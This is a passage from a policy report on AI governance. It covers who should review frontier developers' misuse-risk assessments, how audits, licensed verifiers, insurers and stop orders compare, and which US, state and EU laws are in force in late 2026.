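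Tests of an open-weight model's safeguards have to account for copying, because one capable group can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for other groups to download. With an API, each group has to get past the safeguards itself unless somebody shares a method that still works. Testers of open-weight models should therefore retrain the model as the most capable likely attacker would, and measure how much the modified version helps the least capable one.

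## Who should review the assessment

The developer that carries out the assessment also wants to sell the model. Brundage (2026) argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' safety claims are accurate. The laws, bills and pledges of 2026 provide for several kinds of reviewer, but many would check only part of the assessment.

### Following the plan and having a good plan

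A reviewer can check whether the developer followed its own plan (*compliance*) and judge whether the plan was good enough (*adequacy*).

Suppose the developer in the running example plans to stage 30 test attacks on its public API and release the model if at most one succeeds. One succeeds, so the developer releases the model. A compliance reviewer would compare the records with the plan and find nothing wrong. An adequacy reviewer would object that one success in 30 is consistent with a failure rate of about 15 per cent. The excess risk could then be 27 million dollars a year, 50 per cent more than the 18 million the developer estimated. The adequacy reviewer would also notice that nobody had tested the trusted-access version.

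Compliance is easier to check, because two auditors with the same plan and records should reach the same answer. Checking it also has some value, since developers do break promises. But a company can always pass by promising less, and a vague plan is the easiest to comply with. Zhu's study of safety policies suggests that several companies have been promising less.

Adequacy therefore needs to be judged against a standard that the developer didn't write. In September 2026, a coalition of campaign groups that includes Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to the Senate to call for binding standards set by the government and mandatory, independent audits. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

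### Six kinds of reviewer

| Reviewer | What it sees | Who pays | What it can compel | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's board or safety team | Potentially everything | The developer | A board can stop a release, but a safety team can often only advise | Its members share the company's assumptions and its wish to release |
| An auditor the developer hires | What the contract allows | The developer, which can hire someone else next year | Nothing, though it can refuse to sign | It keeps clients by being lenient |
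| A licensed independent assessor | What the licensing law guarantees | Usually the developer | Access to records, and sometimes a government response | Developers choose the most lenient licence holder |
| Examiners stationed inside the company | Decisions while staff are making them | The government, sometimes through fees on the industry | Whatever their agency's powers allow | They come to think like their hosts, or nobody acts on their warnings |
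| A government institute | Models that developers submit, and sometimes secret intelligence | Taxpayers | Nothing in a voluntary scheme, a good deal under EU law | It has too few staff, or politicians change its priorities |
| An insurer | What it asks for before it offers cover | The developer, through premiums | A higher price, or no cover | It ignores losses above the policy limit |

The developer's own board has the best access but is the least independent. Directors also depend on summaries from the staff whose work they are supposed to check. Still, only an internal review can happen every week, and outside reviewers need its records.

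Stationing examiners inside a company solves much of the access problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every US nuclear plant, pays for them largely through fees on the industry, and limits how long they can stay at one site so they don't become too close to the staff. But examiners also need to get companies to fix the problems they find. Federal Reserve examiners had found serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, and the Fed concluded in its own review that they hadn't done enough to make the bank fix them.

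### What the laws already require

Under California's SB 53, a large developer must assess the catastrophic risk from using its models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. The developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. Its report on each new model must say to what extent outside evaluators were involved.

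This arrangement gives the state early notice of risks that no customer would see. But the office receives the developer's summary of its own assessment, and SB 53 doesn't let the office test the model. If the developer reports that the six criminals would gain little from a stolen employee account, the office can't tell which baseline the developer used. A standard format, like the one GovAI recommends for biological uplift, would make the summaries more useful.

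The most detailed study of how to implement SB 53 is Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The title describes the theory behind the law. Companies hold most of the expertise, so SB 53 relies on them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. The report defends this as a way to avoid both acting too early, which may lock in bad policies, and acting too late, which may leave people exposed to serious harm. It treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for later rules.

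That defence is reasonable if the checking happens. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment, and it lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the early choices that will shape how the state manages risk. Detail matters especially to reviewers, because if a framework says only that the company "uses red teams where appropriate", even an excellent auditor has almost nothing to check.

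California has since begun to build the missing profession. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two recently signed laws:

- **SB 813** sets up a framework for independent verification organisations that can assess AI models for safety and risk.
- **AB 1405** creates a state registry of AI auditors who check compliance with state law, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity.

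SB 813 is therefore closer to a review of adequacy, and AB 1405 to a review of compliance. On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations, not yet adopted, that would go further. The state would set baseline standards itself, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.

Illinois has chosen the more familiar yearly audit. Its SB 315 introduces independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam's law firm summary, *United States*. Besides having the limits already described, a yearly audit can come too late. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and Mythos 5.2 in November, so an annual auditor might first examine a model after its successor had replaced it.

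The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough to establish compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026.

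Under the EU's code of practice, signatories must assess at least once a year whether they have followed their framework and whether it is still adequate, and send the result to the AI Office. Signatories carry out these assessments themselves, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on them. The code separately calls for independent external evaluators to test models, but makes exceptions, for example when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

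### The FRONTIER Act's two reviews

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill whose definition of catastrophic risk appeared earlier, would have different reviewers assess compliance and adequacy. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains how.

| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have one | Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period |
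| How often | Every year | Continuously |
| Reviewer | An independent auditor | An independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |
| What happens to the result | The developer publishes a redacted report and sends it to federal officials and participating states | The organisation must report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |

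The licensed organisation could see unredacted records at any time. It could subcontract specialised work, such as a biological test, but would remain responsible for all of it. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether these organisations were still independent of the industry. This is a sensible precaution because they would depend on a few very rich clients.

The June draft of the bill, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026), defined a single "audit and assessment" that covered both compliance and adequacy. Under the later bill, a developer between the two spending limits would get only the compliance audit. The developer's framework would have to meet minimum requirements set by the Commerce Department, so the audit's value depends heavily on those requirements.

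The test for adequacy is also weaker than it sounds. The organisation asks whether the developer has reduced risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the running example, the model without safeguards adds 180 million dollars of expected harm a year, so if its benefits are worth 5 billion dollars a year, it passes on a literal reading of the test. The organisation should also ask whether a fairly cheap safeguard could remove most of the remaining risk. The bill also lets a private firm paid by the developer decide how much risk is acceptable.

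As introduced, the bill would also stop states from imposing new audit duties, and Trahan's summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Her November outline would instead keep state laws that protect people better, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would also add audits for AI systems that help build their successors, and that the bill's Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes.

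### Voluntary schemes

Federal review is currently voluntary. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 told agencies to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The White House finished the framework, which covers hacking capabilities, in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But it still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

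Under this scheme, government testers examine the model but don't review the developer's assessment. They might find that a model breaks into networks more easily than its developer claimed, which would be very useful. Going by the public description, though, they would not check whether the developer had chosen sensible scenarios or kept its promises. Testing for hacking would also leave any biological assessment unreviewed.

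On 29 September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's measures as largely voluntary, with internal and external auditors assessing safety. Steinbock's opinion piece *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) says the companies also promised supervision by their boards, and attacks the accord for having no means of enforcement. The criticism seems right, because a company can honour a promise of "independent external auditing" by asking a friendly firm a narrow question.

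*Embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the developer for long periods, could see much more. Dario Amodei proposed them in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to accepting them. Sam Altman then pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. At the end of November, Amodei outlined a law that would give such evaluators "employee-like access", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. In December, Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, repeated the call for access to developers' internal systems, according to Daily Sabah.

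An embedded evaluator could notice that the developer ran 60 test attacks and reported only the better 30, which an auditor who arrives after the release might never learn. But the company can overrule an evaluator who objects to a release, just as it can overrule an employee. Under a voluntary pledge, the company also picks the evaluators, decides what "employee-like" access means and can end the arrangement. The pledge would be worth much more if evaluators could publish their objections, or take them to a regulator, without the company's permission.

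### Proposals for a public standard

Several proposals would have the government decide what counts as adequate. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, which the Senate Commerce Committee published on 7 October in *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), has six principles. Under it, NIST would write risk-based standards, government and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would verify before release that developers met the standards. MeriTalk reports that developers would also have to give qualified testers the access they need. Cantwell is the senior Democrat on the committee, and her party's victory in November puts her in line to chair it.

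*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a short document from November, follows nuclear regulation more closely. Its text names no author or sponsor, so a reader can't tell which politician or office stands behind it. It has three parts:

1. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would agree within six months on hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires.
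2. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies with the most advanced models. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check whether the safeguards fit the hazard level.
3. AI for high-risk military and intelligence work would need documented risk assessments and independent tests before use.

The division between the first two parts is the document's best feature. Public agencies decide what is adequate, and the examiner checks whether a particular company meets that standard. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission divides the work in roughly this way, so an examiner under pressure from a company can point to a rule instead of defending a personal opinion.

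The hazard scale would be harder to write than the document suggests. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold, and an AI model has no such inventory. An AI scale would have to use exposure and test results, which are often uncertain. Six months seems short for settling this, because developers haven't agreed on a baseline.

The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would make government testing compulsory. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. Developers could generally release the model only if they followed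 the agency's recommendations.

Put side by side, fewer of these schemes deal with adequacy than their titles suggest.

| Scheme | Status | Does someone outside check compliance? | Does someone outside judge adequacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Only through state enforcement | No |
| SB 813 | Signed | Possibly | Yes, where a verifier assesses safety and risk |
| AB 1405 | Signed | Yes, with state law | No |
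| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill | Yes | Only against federal minimum requirements |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Bill | In part | Yes, for the largest developers |
| Executive order | Voluntary | No | No, though tests may contradict the developer |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Depends on the auditor's instructions | Depends on the auditor's instructions |
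| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Could do | Could do |
| Cantwell's framework | Proposal | Yes, with federal standards | The standards would settle it |
| November framework | Proposal | Yes, with the hazard scale | The scale would settle it |

### Who pays the reviewer

An auditor who depends on the developer for future contracts has a reason to be lenient. The developer can also consult several auditors in private and publish only a favourable opinion. If five auditors each have a 70 per cent chance of rejecting a weak assessment, and their judgements are independent, the developer has an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one who will approve it.

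*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides good evidence that changing who pays auditors changes what they report. It describes an experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory hired its own auditor, and auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. Measuring pollution is much easier than judging a threat scenario, so random rechecks might work less well for AI, but assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund should work much the same way.

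Some evaluators try to manage the conflict themselves. Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests models privately for AI developers, launched a public tracker of model risks in December. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest. These measures help somewhat, but the developers it grades in public may still be its private customers. It also built 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes its own models.

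Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, prefers insurers to hired auditors. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes compulsory liability insurance for developers of dangerous models. An insurer that approves a bad assessment may have to pay for the damage, whereas a hired auditor usually loses some reputation, and only if the mistake is discovered. The insurer therefore has a reason to demand good tests and to charge more when the developer refuses.

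The insurer does have an incentive to reduce the risk, but only for losses up to the policy limit. Suppose it covers up to 500 million dollars of the 2 billion that an attack on the payments processor would cost. With safeguards that stop 90 per cent of assisted attempts, the model adds 18 million dollars of expected harm a year, of which the insurer would pay 4.5 million. A precaution that costs 5 million a year and halves the risk would save society 9 million, but it would save the insurer only 2.25 million, so the insurer would have no reason to insist on it.

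The rarity of attacks weakens the incentive further. At 0.019 successful attacks a year, an insurer would wait about 50 years on average for one, and could collect premiums on a badly judged policy for decades. Many American insurers have also been excluding AI from their policies. Weil anticipates part of this problem and would use punitive damages to make developers pay for risks too large to insure. Even so, insurers seem more useful for losses in the hundreds of millions than for the worst attacks. They would also still need someone to judge whether the biological tests were any good.

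### How much the public can know

Parts of a misuse assessment have to stay secret because publishing them would help attackers, but a review has little value if the reviewer sees only what the public sees.

The usual proposal is that a reviewer with security clearance reads the assessment and the public gets a summary. A cleared reviewer could be trusted with the developer's secrets, and could also use secret intelligence to check the developer's guess about the number of attackers. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the clearances and the capacity to replace government reviews. That is a reason to give some of them clearance, as well as to have government reviewers.

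If the developer writes the public summary, or decides alone what to remove from it, the summary can make an unfavourable review look reassuring. The reviewer should therefore write and sign the summary. It should state the conclusion, the questions the reviewer did not examine and the general reason for each omission. Readers could then learn that the reviewer disagreed with the baseline for one biological scenario without learning which step the scenario concerned. The White House framework fails this modest standard because it is unpublished, so the public can't see what the testers are looking for.

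Giving outsiders access also creates security risks. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access that the company had given to a contractor, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026). An embedded evaluator with unrestricted access from a laptop at home would likewise add a new route for theft. Reviewers therefore need secure rooms, monitored accounts and background checks at least as strict as those for the developer's own staff.

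### Too few people who can do it

A reviewer of a biological scenario needs to understand laboratory work, statistics, language models and how attackers get around filters. Few people understand all four, and most of them can earn more working for a developer. The Carnegie report's list of contributors shows how small the group is. Since working on the report, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen has joined the California office that receives the internal-use summaries. Such moves spread knowledge, but they also mean reviewers may be checking the work of former colleagues or future employers.

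A shortage of reviewers can weaken a strict review requirement. Gottheimer and Lawler's bill would let a developer release its model if the government missed the review deadline. Suppose that twelve developers each submitted four models a year, and that each review occupied one team for 30 days. The agency would need about four teams working year-round. With two teams, half of the 48 models could be released without a finished review. Barring release until the review is complete would protect the public better, but it would delay even careful developers when the agency was short of staff.

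OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) reports that in October, NIST's AI centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and two security agencies recommended independent external auditors, among other precautions for training and testing AI agents, though such auditors will take time to train.

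Experts are scarce, so for now it makes sense to have them judge adequacy and review the few scenarios that could kill the most people. Ordinary auditors can check whether a company kept its records, ran the promised number of tests and closed the accounts it said it would close.

### A checklist for judging a review

1. **Which question did the reviewer answer?** "The company followed its framework" says nothing about whether the framework was any good.
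2. **Who wrote the standard?** If the developer did, look for what it left out or recently weakened.
3. **Who chose the reviewer, who pays, and who can dismiss them?** The developer should disclose every reviewer it consulted, including those whose opinions it didn't publish.
4. **What did the reviewer examine?** The review should cover internal use, trusted access and any open-weight version as well as the public API.
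5. **Did the reviewer see the raw results?** These include failed tests, abandoned tests and disagreements among staff.
6. **Did the reviewer repeat anything?** Rerunning a few tests, chosen without the developer's help, is much stronger evidence than reading a report about them.
7. **Did the team have the right skills?** A good network security firm may be unable to judge a virology trial.
8. **What could the reviewer do about a serious objection?** Check whether they could publish it or report it to a regulator, and whether the developer had to reply.
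9. **Who decided what to withhold?** The public version should say what kind of material is missing and who has seen it.
10. **When did the review take place?** A review that finished after the release could not have influenced it, and one from before the latest update may describe a different model.

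## What the result should oblige the developer to do

Suppose a model may add at most 0.01 successful attacks a year of the kind the six criminals are planning. This limit is invented, like the other figures in the example. If the safeguards stop 90 per cent of assisted attempts, the model adds 0.009 attacks a year and passes, but if they stop 80 per cent, it adds 0.018 and fails. The consequences for a developer whose model fails depend on who set the limit and who can enforce it.

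The table lists six ways to bind a developer, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Way of binding | Trigger | Who decides | Sanction | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the assessment | A new model or a major change to one | The developer | Criticism, or a fine for false statements | SB 53's model reports | Nobody can check the report, or nobody acts on it |
| Follow its own plan | A threshold in the plan | The developer, and a court if the state sues | A fine | SB 53, RAISE Act | The plan is vague, or the developer changes it |
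| Meet a government standard | A threshold in law | A regulator | Fines and orders to fix the problem | EU AI Act | The standard is vague or out of date |
| Obtain approval | Any planned release of a covered model | A regulator | No release | American AI Security Act (a bill) | Reviews take too long, or the model goes out unreviewed |
| Obey a stop order | A finding of imminent danger | A minister or a judge | Daily fines, possibly prison | FRONTIER Act (a bill) | It comes too late, or officials abuse it |
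| Pay for harm, or insure against it | Actual harm | A court | Damages | Ordinary injury law | Victims can't prove the model's part, or the developer can't pay |

Laws often combine several of these. Liability is listed last because a developer can't satisfy it by filing the right documents, though it takes effect only after harm has occurred.

### Publication and the developer's own plan

California's SB 53 mainly requires a large developer to publish and follow its own safety framework. The developer must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

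New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in 2025 also banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed that ban, so New York too will mostly enforce developers' own commitments.

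These fines are small for the companies concerned. A developer with revenue of 5 billion dollars a year earns 1 million in under two hours.

A developer can also change its plan. Under SB 53, it has 30 days after a material change to its framework to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. If its framework contained the limit of 0.01 attacks a year, it could raise the limit to 0.02, release the model with safeguards that stop only 80 per cent of attempts, and publish the new limit and its reasons up to 30 days after the change.

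Many companies' frameworks are so vague that an assessment result would not require changing them. Stelling and her co-authors at SaferAI scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so most could improve a good deal by adopting what others already do.

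Every company assessed scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who had the final say. A state that sued a company for breaking such a plan would struggle to show what the company had promised.

Stelling and colleagues judged the companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly. They used a standard that SaferAI helped develop, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But when the law requires a company to follow its document, the wording matters.

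### Two plans under pressure

A company's plan can still affect what it does. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet strengthened controls. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level.

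OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, only a small group of testers would get its full cyber abilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI responded to the finding by limiting who could use those abilities, but it still released the model.

SB 53 has required OpenAI to follow its published framework since January, so this wasn't purely voluntary. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, decided Astra had crossed it and judged the restrictions good enough. A company with different standards might have waited longer or not called the model Critical at all.

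Anthropic, by contrast, withdrew its main promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace.

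That argument is serious because a company that pauses alone gives up income and influence, and the public may be no safer. But under the new condition, the promise no longer applies in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is probably greatest.

The blogger thezvi describes a public exchange about this record in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the lost commitment among his reasons for doubting Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of costly decisions, including very strict biology filters and the delay of Mythos.

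In November, Anthropic slowed down even though no pledge required it to. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that it postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its parameters. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article on a site that reposts news and commentary, adds that new frontier releases are on hold until Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse. If that is right, the company is holding back because of a weakness in its safeguards, as its old pledge would have required, but without that pledge outsiders couldn't have counted on it to do so.

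### Standards and approval

The EU's AI Act binds developers regardless of what they have promised. A developer whose general-purpose model poses systemic risks must test the model, assess and reduce those risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For the company with 5 billion dollars in revenue, the maximum would be 150 million dollars. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

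However, the Act doesn't state how much risk is acceptable. Developers that sign the code of practice set their own criteria, so the limit of 0.01 attacks a year could still be the developer's own figure. The AI Office would have the power to object that it is too high.

In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days of the bill becoming law. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a uniform national standard with duties that depend on a developer's size. Breaking its reporting and audit rules could cost a developer $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

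The bill does little to make developers fix problems that fall short of an emergency. If a licensed verifier finds that one of the largest developers has inadequate precautions, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the problem. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets penalties for refusing the assessment, denying access or failing to report, but none for leaving the problem unfixed. The Commerce Department could partly correct this, since the bill requires it to make rules on when corrective action is mandatory. Without such rules, a developer whose safeguards stopped 80 per cent of misuse attempts could promise improvements for next year and keep selling the model.

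Requiring approval before release would prevent this. Under Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, a developer could generally release a model only if it followed the National Security Agency's recommendations. A regulator with this power doesn't have to prove that anybody broke a rule, because the developer needs permission. But requiring approval would delay every model, including the safe ones, and it would come too late for dangers during internal use, such as theft by an employee.

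Amodei's proposals of 30 November would cover that earlier stage. According to InfoCom, government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests, and developers would have to assess the risks of internal training and use as well as release. The law could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. In the running example, such a law could stop the model at 80 per cent even if no attack were close.

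### Stop orders

The US government has already used export controls to suspend Anthropic's most advanced models, in June 2026. *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (The News International, 2026) reports Anthropic's account that access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the restriction.

Export controls exist mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign adversaries. They don't require the government to publish a finding that a model could cause a catastrophe, and American courts have little power to review export control orders. CNA notes that the Trump administration had banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February. A published finding would have made it easier to test whether the suspension was a reprisal, which the ban alone doesn't show.

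The FRONTIER Act would create a power designed for the purpose. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, in these steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets a chance to respond and fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. A provisional order takes effect. It lasts at most 45 days.
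3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and has to show adequate evidence.
4. A final order can follow, with written reasons. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal needs a new finding.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it.

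Each violation of an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary could also limit an order to certain users, uses or forms of access, so a developer might not have to withdraw a whole model because it had a dangerous cyber ability.

No court could review a provisional order before a final one, except on constitutional grounds. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. The June suspension lasted 19 days, so it would have ended before a judge had to review it.

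The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued any other way would be unenforceable. But the government could presumably still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping a model away from a rival country.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of harm. Read literally, this means a risk can be imminent even if an attack is not. An excess of 0.018 attacks a year, or about one extra attack every 56 years, might then qualify if the Secretary thought it material. A court might well read "imminent" more strictly.

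Anthropic's October draft bill would make it harder to suspend a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the risk was foreseeable, imminent and on the bill's short list, and no other agency could suspend a model. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that critics objected to this high threshold and to the lack of licensing for evaluators. Anthropic promised to rewrite a different part, the wording that would override state laws, because it was "not precise enough".

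Asking a judge first gives the developer an independent hearing before it loses any business. Whether the delay is dangerous depends on the model. In the running example, even the unprotected model adds only about 3.5 million dollars of expected harm for each week of delay. But if the developer is about to publish the parameters, even a day's delay matters, because no later order can retrieve the copies.

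Officials could also misuse a stop power. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would hold the "kill switch". The usual answer is to require time limits, written reasons and court review. The FRONTIER Act has all three, although court review comes late, and Congress would get a copy of each order within three days. Refusing to write a stop power into law would still leave officials with the export-control route, which lacked most of these protections.

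### What is in force in December 2026

| Law or proposal | Status | Heaviest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal or recall |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | Bill in the House | $1 million per violation per day |
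| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders | Bill in the House | $10 million per violation per day; prison |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft, under revision | A court order halting the model |

The U.S. House of Representatives referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on 23 July 2026 and had recorded no further action by 9 September. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Trahan may advance a revised version without Obernolte. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless this one passes before 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. Lau and colleagues also mention that the Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, wants the government to have power to halt catastrophically risky models, so support for the idea extends beyond safety campaigners.

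### The argument for binding duties

The case for legal duties rests on three premises. First, most of the loss from a catastrophic attack falls on people outside the company. Second, the developer controls access to the model and holds the evidence about it. Third, the developer can withdraw a voluntary promise. If all three are true, someone other than the developer should decide how much precaution is enough and be able to enforce that decision.

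In the running example, an attack costs outsiders (the payments processor and its customers) 2 billion dollars, while the developer may lose only some reputation. Like the insurer with a policy limit, a developer that counted only its own losses would probably not pay 5 million dollars a year for a precaution that saved other people 9 million.

Critics can answer that criminals cause this harm, not the company whose tool they use. American law often reflects that view. In 2005, for example, Congress shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products.

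But courts have also held landlords responsible for foreseeable break-ins that a working lock would have prevented, which doesn't make the burglars any less guilty. A developer that runs a model on its own computers is more like the landlord than the knife maker, because it can inspect each request, refuse it and close the account, and a knife maker can't do anything similar. A developer that publishes the model's parameters can't do these things either, but only because it chose to give up that control.

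The premise about control is weaker when criminals can get the same help from a rival's model, because restricting this one then achieves little. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

A law that applies to every leading developer in a country keeps them from losing customers to a less careful domestic rival, but it can't bind a foreign company that publishes its model's parameters. In the example, a six-month lead over models anyone can download still prevents an expected 0.045 attacks, worth 90 million dollars, and gives banks time to improve their defences. But the objection grows stronger as the lead shrinks, and it is hard to justify a strict duty on a model that adds almost nothing to what anyone can download.

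Anthropic's change of policy supports the premise about voluntary commitments. According to InfoCom, its CEO, Dario Amodei, now argues that one company backing out of such commitments is enough to endanger the public. The usual objection to legal requirements is that laws are slow to change, so a bad rule may last for years when a company could correct its own policy in weeks.

The FRONTIER Act partly supports this worry. Commerce would have to review its requirements for frameworks every year, which is sensible. But it could only raise the computing power and spending thresholds above which the law applies, never lower them. If better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train, Commerce would need a new law to cover them. Lawmakers can avoid this by letting the regulator move the thresholds in both directions. A regulator will still be slower than a company, but it has less to gain from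 weakening the rule.

### Uncertain numbers and lost benefits

A stronger objection is that the estimates are too uncertain to have legal consequences. The expected loss in the example could be wrong by a factor of 100, so a fine based on it would look arbitrary.

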